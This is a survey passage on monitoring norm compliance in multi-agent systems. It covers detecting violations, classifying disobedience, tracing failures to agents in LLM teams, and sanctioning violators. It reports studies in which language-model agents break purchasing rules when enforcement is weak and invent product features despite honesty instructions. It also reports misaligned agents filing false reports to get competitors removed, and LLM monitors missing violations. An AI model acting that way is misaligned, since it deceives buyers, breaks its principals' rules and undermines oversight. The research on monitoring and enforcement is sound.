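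A more serious difficulty is that agents avoid things for many reasons. Drivers may stay off the service road because it is full of potholes, and the counts would be the same as if driving on it were prohibited. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost can produce false prohibitions. They assume that agents don't get in each other's way, but a traffic jam on the service road would have the same effect as the potholes. With few observations, the method produces many false obligations, since the first few drivers will have a lot in common by chance. The observer also needs a record with no gaps and must identify each agent's plan correctly from it.

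There is little evidence on how well the method works. Oren and Meneguzzi mention an unpublished test of a simpler form, in which a newcomer watched simulated drivers who had to keep to the correct side of the road and avoid certain areas. The newcomer identified the norms when all the drivers complied. Oren and Meneguzzi left a detailed evaluation for later.

More recent experiments test language models on a similar task. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or other public place with up to nine other agents and one hidden norm. They made up 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take, so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew. The newcomer can see everybody's moves, and a red cross marks any agent that breaks the norm. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks using what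 it has concluded about the norm.

The best of seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of the tests. The models could sometimes correct themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from watching other agents comply or incur sanctions, and extra training barely improved this. Oren and Meneguzzi's observer has to learn entirely from watching others, without seeing any sanctions marked.

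Language models also confuse habits with norms. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put models in a debating community that enforced made-up norms about who could take part. When other members had personal habits that no norm required, the models copied those habits along with the norms. They still did this when Wynn and colleagues penalised unnecessary imitation.

### Learning from examples and written norms

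If members of a community have already judged many acts, a program can learn from their judgments. *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2021) describes a program that does this for vandalism on Wikipedia. Wikipedia prohibits vandalism, but its members can disagree about which edits qualify. The program learns from past edits using logistic model trees, which group edits by their features and then estimate how likely each edit in a group is to be vandalism.

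The program also shows the editor which features of an edit caused it to be classified as a violation, so the editor can correct a mistake or dispute a wrong accusation. However, the method needs many judged examples, and if the community's standards change, it will keep reproducing past judgments until somebody supplies new examples.

A language model can instead read the norm itself. He, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) ran an early pilot study of this in *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models*. They generated 80 stories about a family of four, each a list of 6 to 30 events, such as somebody entering the study or moving a tomato to a crate. They asked three models whether the family had broken any of ten household norms. Three people also judged each story, and their majority view served as the correct answer.

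GPT-4 gave the correct answer 86% of the time, Mixtral 81% and Llama 2 58%. GPT-4 was right every time about a norm against entering an occupied bathroom, but only 62.5% of the time about a norm for keeping fruit and vegetables, except bananas, in the refrigerator. He et al. suggest that the models' general knowledge of what belongs in a refrigerator may have conflicted with the norm. GPT-4 also did better on prohibitions (90%) than on obligations (82.5%).

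These figures make the models look better than they were, because most of the judgments concerned norms that nobody had broken. GPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that people found, and it reported a violation in 4% of the cases where people found none. Given those rates, its 86% accuracy implies that about 21% of the judgments concerned violations, so a monitor that never reported any would have scored about 79%, well above Llama 2 and almost level with Mixtral. If only 2% of the judgments had concerned violations, matching the rate of speeding in the earlier highway example, only about 20% of GPT-4's alarms would be correct.

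The scoring was part of the problem. GPT-4 often answered that it couldn't determine whether a violation had occurred, and He and colleagues counted this as "no violation" because the human judges had never given that answer. Criado and Such's work on incomplete observation showed that an "unknown" verdict is useful to a monitor, so some of the 51% may have been reasonable caution.

Later models score much higher on an easier test. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories and 30 comic strips about familiar norms, such as knocking on a door and not littering. The models had to name the norm and answer questions about whether anyone had broken it and how bystanders reacted. GPT-4o answered 98.75% of the questions correctly for the stories and 92.5% for the comics. The five models averaged 95.33% and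 83.58%. They had the most trouble when a character punished bystanders for failing to punish a violator.

The 86% and 98.75% scores come from different tasks, so the rise doesn't measure progress in monitoring. Each of these stories is about 100 words long and built around one well-known norm, whereas the 2024 models had to check ten household rules against a list of events. GPT-4o also wrote the stories, and two of the three researchers decided the correct answers.

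Monitoring agents at work is harder, because their records are longer and the rules are specific to an organisation. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) introduced *PolicyGuardBench*, a benchmark of about 60,000 items that tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded steps break a written policy. The paper found that existing guardrails, the programs that screen agents' behaviour for safety, do not carry over well to this task. This is unsurprising, since an agent can break a company's refund rule without doing anything dangerous.

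Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, used a small model, GPT-5 mini, to judge whether agents broke norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. The agents competed in three simulations: advertising products, running chatbots and fishing a shared lake. Ye and Steinhardt compared the small model's verdicts with those of a more expensive model, GPT-5.4. The two models agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, and where they differed, the smaller one tended to miss violations rather than report false ones. GPT-4 had also tended to miss violations in the household stories. But agreement between two models doesn't establish that either is accurate, since both may make the same mistakes.

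Sometimes the record alone doesn't contain enough information for any model to reach the right verdict. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies violations that depend on facts the agent cannot see. For example, sending a document to a colleague may look harmless unless one knows that the colleague has moved to a team without access to it. Wu and Gong had people review 600 records of agents' behaviour, and the reviewers changed 32 of the original labels. To supply the missing facts, they give the monitor a map of relevant information about the organisation. The monitor works out how each proposed action would change that map, then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification.

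### Behaviour that is new but permitted

New behaviour that no norm forbids is a difficult test for all of these methods. Suppose the highway authority decides that electronically linked cars may drive five metres apart at up to 100 km/h. The next morning, the first linked convoy passes a camera at 100 km/h. The camera records the speed and the gaps but can't detect the radio link. None of the experiments above included a case like this, so we can only infer from each method's design how it would respond.

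A case-based monitor would probably flag the convoy, because the most similar stored cases are of aggressive drivers tailgating. The confidence score used by Borck and colleagues wouldn't prevent this, because it measures only how consistently the retrieved cases are labelled. If nine of the ten are tailgaters, the confidence is 0.9. The monitor would return "unknown" only if the convoy fell below the minimum similarity to every stored case. For that, it would have to record a feature that distinguishes convoys, such as all the cars braking at the same instant. Borck and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't recognise new kinds of behaviour, and it doesn't learn while in use. A monitor that completed the usual case-based cycle could at least store the corrected case and recognise the next convoy.

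If Oren and Meneguzzi's observer has driving five metres apart in its plan library but has never seen anyone do it, it will wrongly treat the practice as forbidden even before the convoy arrives. The counting version is also slow to drop the prohibition. If 10,000 drivers have already passed without driving that close and the threshold is 5, it drops the prohibition only after seeing 2,000 drivers in convoys. The simpler version, which assumes that nobody breaks norms, would drop it after seeing one. The counting version tolerates violators by discounting rare behaviour, so it also discounts the first drivers to use a new permission, because they are just as rare.

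A program trained on past judgments would probably flag the convoy too, since every five-metre gap in its examples would count as tailgating. If it output reasons as the Wikipedia program does, it would list the gap, and the drivers could reply that the new rule exempts them.

A language model that reads the norms has the best chance of getting this right, because the permission is in the text and the model doesn't need to have seen a convoy before. Its general knowledge that tailgating is dangerous could still override the written rule, much as may have happened when GPT-4 judged the refrigerator case. One safeguard is to make the model justify each accusation. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a monitor has to quote the clause it accuses an agent of breaking, and a simple program checks that the quotation is genuine. The model then reviews the finding and rejects it if the rule was optional,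 didn't apply to that agent or situation, or was satisfied. This review should find the convoy's exemption, but the model may repeat its mistake because it is checking its own accusation.

The exemption depends on a radio link that the camera can't detect, so even a perfect reading of the rules wouldn't settle the case. Without the link, the same five-metre gap would be a violation. The authority would have to get a record of the link from the cars before deciding whether to fine anyone.

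## Explaining why an agent broke a norm

If a monitor detects a car breaking the speed limit at 120 km/h, the right response depends on the reason. The violation may call for a fine if the driver was in a hurry, a waiver if a passenger was dying, better instructions if the car never received the limit, or a new limit if the old one no longer serves its purpose. In their paper on disobedience, Slavkovik and colleagues therefore argue that an authority has to find out why agents commit violations as well as detect them, and it usually has to start by asking the agents.

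### Four kinds of disobedience

Slavkovik and colleagues divide disobedience, which is always intentional, into four kinds.

Direct disobedience is breaking a rule for gain. One example is a driverless taxi that speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner, because it either expects to get away with it or considers the fine worth paying. A justified exception is a violation for which the agent has a good reason, such as a passenger's medical emergency, and which it would commit whether or not anybody was watching.

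Civil disobedience is a public violation meant to change the rule. For example, activists post images of breasts on a platform that bans them because they think the ban hinders public health work, including videos that teach people to check themselves for cancer. Trolling is also public, but the troll has no argument to make. In the example of trolling, a car always exceeds the speed limit, whatever it is, because its owner wants everyone to know that they can afford to ignore the law.

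| | Argument offered | Publicity | Attitude to the sanction | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional violation | excuse | indifferent | wants to avoid it | none |
| Direct disobedience | none | wants to hide | wants to avoid it | none |
| Justified exception | justification | indifferent | wants to avoid it | the norm will not be applied |
| Civil disobedience | explanation | wants to be seen | accepts it | the rule will change |
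| Trolling | none | wants to be seen | accepts it | the sanction will change |

Two entries in the table are a little odd. The paper's text allows direct disobedients to offer excuses or explanations, but never justifications, while the table gives them no argument at all. The other odd entry concerns an owner who enjoys paying fines, and who is unlikely to expect the fines to change. It makes more sense as advice to the authority, since its fines clearly don't deter this owner.

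### Excuses, justifications and explanations

An excuse shows that complying was out of the agent's control. In a justification, the agent admits that it chose to break the norm and gives reasons why it should escape the sanction. An explanation only shows how the violation came about. Slavkovik and colleagues use "explanation" for civil disobedience because the protester could have complied and isn't asking to escape the sanction.

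Suppose the traffic authority asks three drivers why they were speeding. One replies, "My speedometer showed 95", which is an excuse. Another replies, "My passenger had stopped breathing", which is a justification. The third replies, "You set this limit for roadworks that finished last year. I'll pay the fine, but you should remove the limit", which is an explanation.

A justification has to meet the highest standard of the three, because the agent must show that obeying wasn't feasible within the existing norms. In their other paper, which is about machines that refuse orders, Slavkovik and colleagues similarly require a justification to show why no other decision was possible. Taken literally, this would rule out any justification for the emergency taxi, which could have kept to the speed limit and arrived later. "Feasible" therefore has to mean something like "possible without serious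 harm".

The disobedience paper also discusses a more usable test from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A violation is strongly justifiable if all impartial and reasonable agents would publicly allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. The emergency taxi easily passes this test, and the taxi in a hurry fails it. An authority can publish in advance a list of the reasons it will accept, since it can't poll every reasonable agent after each speeding offence.

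### From a speed reading to a response

Slavkovik and colleagues put that list in an enforcement policy, which they keep separate from the norms themselves. The policy states which arguments the authority accepts and which response follows each kind of violation. The authority then handles each event in four stages:

1. Monitor. The authority opens a case for every event it observes and works out which norms applied and whether the agent broke any. If something important is missing, such as the agent's reason, it tries to find out. When the new information changes the context, it checks again whether there was a violation.
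2. Check claims. An argument passes if it is relevant to the violation, fits the recorded account of what happened and doesn't conflict with reliable evidence. If a justification passes and the policy allows a waiver for it, the case is an exception and goes no further.
3. Classify. The authority tests the remaining violations in a fixed order. An accepted excuse makes the violation unintentional. It is civil disobedience if the agent declared it publicly as a protest, gave an acceptable explanation and is ready to take the sanction. It is trolling if the agent declared it publicly, offered no argument, showed signs of provocation such as boasting, and wanted the sanction. Everything else is direct disobedience.
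4. Respond. An unintentional violation usually brings a milder response and clearer information. The other three bring a sanction. The authority also uses direct disobedience to review its monitoring and keeps a record of civil disobedience for whoever revises the rules, but it keeps trolls out of that record.

Suppose a camera records two cars at 120, and both claim that a passenger was having a heart attack. The first car's log shows that it rerouted to the hospital two minutes before the camera recorded it, and the hospital admitted a patient from the car. The claim is relevant and the evidence supports it. The policy allows waivers for medical emergencies, so the authority records a violation, classifies it as an exception and waives the fine, without changing the speed limit.

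The second car's log shows that it passed the hospital exit and stopped at a football stadium. This contradicts the claim, so the authority can't grant a waiver and moves on to classifying the violation. The driver offered no excuse, announced no protest and didn't boast, so the authority classifies the violation as direct disobedience and fines the driver.

If the stadium's doctor later confirms that she treated the passenger there, the authority can reopen the case. It must keep the old entry and openly record the change from "direct" to "exception", because it also uses its records to judge its own rules and monitoring.

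### Where the classification can go wrong

Most of the information used to tell the classes apart comes from the agents themselves. An agent declares whether it acted publicly, states its reasons and says whether it accepts the sanction. Slavkovik and colleagues assume that nobody outside the agent knows how it works internally, so the authority can't inspect it to check whether the stated reason was the real one.

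The policy checks agents' claims, but in its minimal form the check only looks for reliable evidence that contradicts them. A car that keeps no log is therefore less likely to be caught lying than one that keeps a detailed log. Lying also carries no extra penalty, because an agent whose justification fails is put in the same class as one that offers no reason. If the fine is 100 euros and 30% of false claims pass, a driver who lies pays 70 euros on average, while a driver who admits to being in a hurry pays 100. The policy could fix both problems by requiring supporting evidence, such as a hospital record, and by penalising false claims.

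Some claims are also easier to check than others. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in distinguishing objective, subjective and practical claims for departing from a norm. A hospital can confirm an objective claim, such as that a patient was present. There is less evidence for subjective claims about what the agent believed or intended, though an authority could require cars to log the speed they measured and the limit they had stored. A protester's sincerity is harder to log, so a troll who learns to say "I'm protesting against this limit" and offers a plausible argument is included in the record, even though it was meant to exclude trolls.

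Slavkovik and colleagues describe "direct" as the class for whatever violations are left over. This creates a problem for agents that can't prove their excuses. Suppose the car with the broken speedometer has no log of its readings and the garage has since replaced the part. If the authority can't validate the excuse, it has to classify the violation as direct disobedience, even though the car never intended to speed. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against this mistake of treating mere failure to conform as true disobedience. Adding a class for "unexplained" violations would solve the problem. The authority might still fine those drivers, but it wouldn't count their violations as evidence that drivers are ignoring the limit on purpose.

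The scheme can also make the opposite mistake and classify a deliberate violation as unintentional. Slavkovik and colleagues cite a list of excuse types from earlier researchers that includes "everyone does it", and the process treats a violation as unintentional if it accepts an excuse of any type. A driver who deliberately does 120 because the rest of the traffic does could therefore be classified with one whose speedometer is broken, since the claim is relevant and true. The list also includes conflict between norms, although the emergency taxi offers such a conflict as a justification.

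The authority may also be wrong about whether a violation occurred. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume an infallible institution, and they leave the right to contest a decision for future work. In the earlier example of a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate, 49 of 67 alarms were for drivers who had kept to the limit. The process offers those drivers three kinds of argument, all of which concede the violation. A driver who says "I was doing 95" has to hope that the authority notices at the first stage that this conflicts with the camera, and checks again.

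Nobody has yet tested the process. Slavkovik and colleagues reply that a toy system in a narrow domain would have taught them no more about the process's weaknesses than analysing the concepts did. That is fair for software, since a program would just follow the definitions. But it would have been informative, and much easier, to give several people the same cases and count how often they chose the same class.

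One of the paper's own examples suggests that people might not classify the same violation in the same way. A household robot with a low battery goes to its charging station instead of bringing its owner a third beer, and the owner may be too drunk to notice. The paper classifies this as direct disobedience, but someone else could accept the low battery as an excuse or the owner's health as a justification. In their paper on refusals, Slavkovik and colleagues place a robot that withholds beer from an alcoholic among the cases with a normative justification.

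The account also covers only one set of norms at a time and leaves out whistleblowers, who break confidentiality to reveal a danger. An anonymous whistleblower can't make the required public declaration, so the process would probably treat the disclosure as direct disobedience unless the policy allowed a waiver.

### Which member of a team caused the failure

An authority can ask an agent for its reasons only if it knows which agent to ask. Suppose three language-model agents control a car. The map agent wrongly reports a speed limit of 120, the planning agent sets the speed to 120, and the checking agent, whose job is to compare the map with the road signs, approves the plan. The planning agent chose the illegal speed, but it had no reason to doubt the map agent's figure.

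Failure attribution is the task of finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), Zhang and colleagues first formalised it for multi-agent systems in 2025 with the benchmark Who&When. They looked for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the car example, that step is the map agent's report.

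Who&When contains 184 failed runs, 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and 126 from teams that the program CaptainAgent assembled automatically. Experts read the records and agreed on the responsible agent and step for each run. Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the same agent and step in three ways: reading the whole record at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly deciding which half contained the error.

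Later methods train the model for this task or organize the record for it. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained on failures with known causes. Its developers obtained these failures by replaying runs with changes and by inserting faults. A method called CHIEF turns the record into a graph of causes and effects and ranks the possible errors in it.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that works backwards from the step where the failure becomes visible. EMFA reconstructs which steps used the output of which earlier steps, then marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where it was corrected. It looks separately for loops in which the agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This produces at most four candidates. A language model judges whether repairing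 each one would have prevented the failure, but EMFA doesn't repeat the run to check.

The table shows how often each method named the right agent and the right step, from the comparison by Liao and colleagues.

| Method | Hand-designed team: agent | Hand-designed team: step | Automatic teams: agent | Automatic teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole record at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
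| One step at a time | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Repeated halving | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

On the automatic teams, all three original methods found the decisive step less often than random choice did. The newer methods are clearly better, but the differences between the best of them are small. On the hand-designed team, EMFA found the step in two more of the 58 runs than CHIEF did. For some competing methods, Liao and colleagues also used published figures instead of running the methods themselves.

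EMFA's performance may depend partly on GPT-4o, the model it used. With three newer open-weight models, its step accuracy fell to 25–29% on the hand-designed team and to about 40% on the automatic ones.

A developer could use these results to decide where to look first, but they aren't accurate enough for assigning penalties. A system that punished whichever agent EMFA named would punish the wrong one in a quarter to a third of cases.

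### Incomplete records and competing definitions

Some of the errors come from incomplete records. Who&When includes what each agent wrote but leaves out the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from such records. They collected 220 failures with complete inputs and outputs from two multi-agent systems and one single agent whose parts they treated separately.

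A language model traced failures much more accurately when it had complete records. With only the outputs, it found the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17% of the time. Adding the inputs and a description of the system raised these figures to 66% and 30%. Letting the model rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33%. In all these tests, the model also had the correct answer to the task the agents had failed. Without that answer, it found the right step only 26% of the time from the complete record and 28% with reruns. A road authority investigating the three-agent car would therefore gain more from logging what each agent received than from a rerun.

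Chen and colleagues also define the responsible step differently. If one agent makes a mistake and a later agent has the job of catching it, they hold that the failure can still be avoided until the later agent misses the mistake. They would blame the checking agent for the speeding car, while the map agent is responsible under the definition behind Who&When. Neither answer is wrong, because repairing the map agent prevents this error, whereas repairing the checking agent also guards against other errors in the map.

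*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that every failure has one decisive step. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 runs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they disagreed about how the agents should have tackled the task. For example, one expert thought an agent should have searched the web first, while another was happy for it to start by writing code.

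In and colleagues keep all of these answers and rank the steps by how many experts chose them. They find that language models, when asked several times, recover much of the experts' range of answers. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made the models look worse than they are by accepting only one correct answer. They are probably partly right, but accepting more answers and allowing more attempts would raise the score of almost any method. Their comparison of the models' reasons with the experts' reasons is better evidence.

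Experts can agree much more closely when the question is narrower. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the earliest mistake responsible for each of 486 failures, ignoring mistakes that the agent later repaired. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming runs averaging 120 steps. The disagreement that In and colleagues observed therefore depends partly on the question they asked, though long records seem hard to judge whichever question is asked.

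Sometimes no agent is to blame. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that MAST, a catalogue of 14 kinds of failure drawn from more than 1,600 runs, attributes as much harm to poor coordination and system design as to the errors of individual models. The task can also be defective. *Verifying the Verifiers* separates agents' mistakes from ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests and broken environments, and human judges agreed closely on these classifications (0.929 on a similar scale). In the system it describes, an agent runs code and tests to identify the cause, instead of relying on the record alone. If the road sign shows 120 by mistake, all three agents in the car did their jobs and the authority needs to replace the sign.

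### Failures that researchers create themselves

Expert judgments are slow and open to dispute, so researchers increasingly create failures whose cause they already know. *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 such failed runs, replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and inserts an error there. It keeps the result only if the error turns success into failure (*ReCast*, 2026). The altered step is then known to have caused the failure, which an expert could not establish by reading an old record.

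However, inserted errors can leave marks that natural ones don't. Xu and Gao's *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of them. A simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found it in all 311. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. The classifier caught this mistake from the wording of a single step, while a person would have to compare the two steps to spot it.

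The way the developers inserted the errors left a second clue, which wasn't visible to this classifier. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained two small language models on these runs, and both learned this shortcut. The models scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. The same change lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, by at most 9 points.

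Xu and Gao also looked at AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes 108 inserted errors with 55 failures that agents produced on their own. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the failures overall. The classifier found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural failures, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. The inserted and natural failures also involve different tasks, since every programming failure was inserted, and this may account for much of the difference in results between the two groups. But a developer who relied on the overall score might choose the classifier because it is cheaper, even though it missed most of the natural failures.

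## Deterring and excluding violators

Once an authority knows which agent broke a norm and has found no good excuse, it can impose a sanction. Whether the sanction deters a self-interested agent depends on what the agent gains from the violation and how likely the authority is to catch the agent.

Suppose driving at 120 km/h saves a driver time worth 10 euros, and the fine for speeding is 40 euros. If the gain is b, the fine is s and the authority detects a violation with probability p, the driver gains on average by speeding when b is greater than p × s. In this example, that is true when the authority detects fewer than 25% of violations.

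False alarms raise the detection rate needed for deterrence. If the authority fines compliant drivers with probability q, a compliant driver loses q × s on average, while a speeding driver gains b − p × s on average. Deterrence then requires (p − q) × s to be at least b. With q = 5%, the authority has to catch 30% of violations instead of 25%. If it fined compliant drivers as often as speeding ones, no fine, however large, would deter speeding.

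With a larger fine, the authority doesn't need to catch as many drivers. At 400 euros, a detection rate of 7.5% is enough even with the false alarms. But compliant drivers would then pay an average of 20 euros per trip in mistaken fines, twice what speeding would save them, and some would stop using the road.

All this assumes that the agent has something to lose. In *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement*, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2009) point out that artificial agents don't feel pain or embarrassment and usually don't care about money. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists sanctions that suit them better. An authority can lower the reward signal of an agent that learns from rewards, take away tools or communication channels, or cut the agent off from other agents. Lowering the reward works only if the agent adjusts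 its behaviour to it. The other two sanctions limit what an agent can do even if it is indifferent to the penalty.

### How language models respond to penalties

Recent experiments suggest that many language models don't respond to penalties as the calculation predicts. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a vendor for toner cartridges. A state regulation required the company to use vendors with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so a violation saved $2,400.

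When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always complied. Okamoto and colleagues then added that audits were random and unlikely to catch a violation, and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell in seven models, including from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. The other five still complied every time.

When the fine is no larger than the saving, breaking the rule is profitable unless detection is certain, so the models that broke it were following the calculation. Surprisingly, mentioning a penalty made the models less compliant than mentioning none. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's (2000) study of day-care centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated it as a price.

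A simpler explanation is that the added text also told the models that enforcement was weak. Without it, they may have assumed worse consequences. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the larger fines always came with a higher chance of an audit.

Some models also ignored penalties that should have deterred them. In another version, the instructions called the rule optional but said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. Buying from a certified vendor was clearly cheaper on average, and four models always did so, but Gemini 3 Flash did only 18% of the time. The company, not the model, would have paid the fine, so a model had a reason to avoid it only if it was trying to save the company money.

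*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) observes that systems built on language models rely less on punishment than older multi-agent systems did, and more on guiding agents beforehand and letting them correct themselves. But guidance can easily fail. In the purchasing experiment, pressure from a manager or employee led to many violations. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models selling products in a simulated market invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings when they faced competition, even though they were told to be honest.

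The marketplace in that simulation can't check whether a product is waterproof, so it relies only on complaints, some of which satisfied buyers make by mistake. If it lowers sellers' ratings in proportion to complaints, it lowers honest sellers' ratings too. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and 6% of satisfied buyers complain. Each round, a seller regains 10% of its missing rating and loses half the complaint rate. An honest seller's rating then settles at 1 − (0.5 × 0.06)/0.10 = 0.7, or three and a half stars out of five.

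Yang and colleagues therefore ignore complaints up to a threshold τ, set slightly above the normal rate of false ones. For a seller with rating r and complaint rate D, the rating falls by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where c sets the overall severity. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty larger for highly rated sellers, because buyers trust them and are less likely to notice a lie. With λ = 3.6, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with a rating near zero for the same excess complaints. In terms of the deterrence calculation, the threshold brings q close to zero, and the extra severity makes up for a lower p.

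The penalty changed the sellers' behaviour when they also received a short note after each fall in their rating, telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. They then invented far fewer features than sellers who faced no penalty for lying. Explaining the rating rule in advance didn't lead to the same self-correction in their reasoning. A language model may therefore need help connecting a loss with its cause. A marketplace could send such notes, but it couldn't make every seller's owner pass them on to the model.

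### Who enforces, and who pays for it

A central authority can punish violators, but the agents can also punish one another. The information the agents need depends on how they punish.

| Who acts | What they do | What they must know |
|---|---|---|
| Central institution | fines, restricts or removes the violator | what agents do throughout the system |
| Partner in the interaction | refuses to cooperate next time | what happened in its own dealings |
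| Observers | spread ratings or gossip | what happened to others, and whom to believe |
| Neighbours | refuse contact and introductions | which of the agents asking for access are violators |

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* argues that a central institution becomes impractical in a large and widely distributed system. A partner needs less information than an institution to punish a violator, but it can do so only if they meet again, and in a large system the violator can move on to new victims. Retaliation can also spread non-compliance. If the norm is to cooperate and the only punishment is to stop cooperating, the punisher has to break the norm too, and the two agents may never cooperate again.

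An agent that punishes another usually has to give something up. In the experiment in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models share a common fund and can then punish one another, spending one token to take three from the target. The whole group benefits if this deters free-riding, but only the punisher spends the token, so each agent is better off if another agent does the punishing. Ye and Steinhardt, describing this work, report that models trained to reason before answering were less cooperative.

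One remedy is a metanorm, a norm under which agents must punish violators or risk being punished themselves. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), which tries this with language models, cites earlier findings that a population needs a lasting group of punishers to keep violators from taking over. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues object that a metanorm only shifts the problem, since somebody then has to punish the agents that ignore it.

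*An Agent-Centric Perspective* gives an example with two levels of sanctions. If Alice misses a deadline and isn't in an emergency, the rules require Bob to fine her within two seconds. If Bob doesn't, the sanction is his removal from the system. This can be the last level if the access-control software removes him automatically, because the software can't choose to skip the removal to avoid the effort.

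Another remedy is to use a form of enforcement that takes little effort, such as gossip. In RepuNet, the system presented in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), each agent judges after an interaction whether it is satisfied with the other's behaviour, decides whether to gossip about it and chooses a listener. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that RepuNet relies on altruistic agents that its designers included, and studies gossip among purely self-interested agents instead.

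### False accusations

If agents can accuse others without consequences for themselves, they can also use accusations against their competitors. Ye and Steinhardt tested this in their advertising, chatbot and fishing simulations by removing any agent that another agent reported. Half of the agents were models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Nobody had trained or told these agents to file false reports, but in the advertising and chatbot simulations they filed so many that compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators. Because q was almost equal to p, removal did little to deter violations.

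The same models reported mostly real violations in the fishing simulation. Ye and Steinhardt suggest this was because overfishing by others reduced a model's own catch, whereas in the other two simulations a model gained from the removal of any competitor.

Having a small language model check each report helped in all twelve combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, but an agent whose report failed the check could file another in the next round without penalty. Ye and Steinhardt therefore tried removing agents that filed false reports. Removal worked best in five of the twelve combinations, all with instructions that hinted at or demanded abuse of the reporting system. But in one combination it did worse than removing agents at random, because it punished honest mistakes as severely as deliberate abuse.

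Their most reliable method gives each agent a reputation for accurate reporting:

reputation = (2 + true reports) / (3 + true reports + penalty points).

The first false report adds k penalty points, the second adds 2k, the third 3k and so on. Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, and the system checks an accused agent only when its accusers' reputations add up to at least 2/3. With k = 3, one false report lowers an agent's reputation to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. The agent stays in the system, but the system soon stops acting on its reports alone. The rising penalty also prevents agents from offsetting regular false reports with true ones. This method came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations.

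### Ostracism by neighbours

In an open peer-to-peer system, such as a file-sharing network, no central authority can remove an agent. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues show how its neighbours can do so instead. Each agent has direct links to a few others and must go through them to reach anyone else:

1. An agent looking for a partner asks a neighbour for its contacts, then asks one of those contacts for more, until it finds a partner. The agents in between are mediators.
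2. The two partners interact by sending encrypted messages through the mediators. In a file-sharing network, a violation might be sending a file that exceeds the size limit.
3. The victim of a violation can reveal the contents to the mediators. They encrypt what the victim reveals and compare the result with the message they passed on, so the victim can't invent a violation.
4. Agents that know about the violation refuse to deal with the violator, refuse to give it their contacts and stop offering it to others as a partner. When all of its neighbours do this, the violator can't reach anyone.

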